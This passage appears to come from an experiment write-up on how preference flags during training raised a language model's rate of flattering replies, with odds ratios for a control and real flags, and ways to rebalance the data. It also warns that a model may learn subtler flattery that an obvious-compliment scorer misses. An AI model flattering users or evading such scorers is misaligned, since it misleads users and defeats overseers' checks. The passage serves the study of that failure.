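The difference between the averages is 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points based on the spread between runs. So flattery grew even without the flags, and the flags probably made it grow further. The control multiplied the odds of flattery by 1.4, and the real flags multiplied them by another 1.4, so the two contributed about equally.

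The developers can deal with the control's share of the growth by telling the writer not to flatter, or by changing the judge if it tends to pick flattering replacements. These changes won't correct the bias in the flags. To correct that, they can discard some pairs in which only the replacement flatters, until flattery is equally common on both sides, then rerun the test. They should also read some of the new responses, because a scorer that detects only obvious compliments would miss a model that had learned to flatter more subtly.
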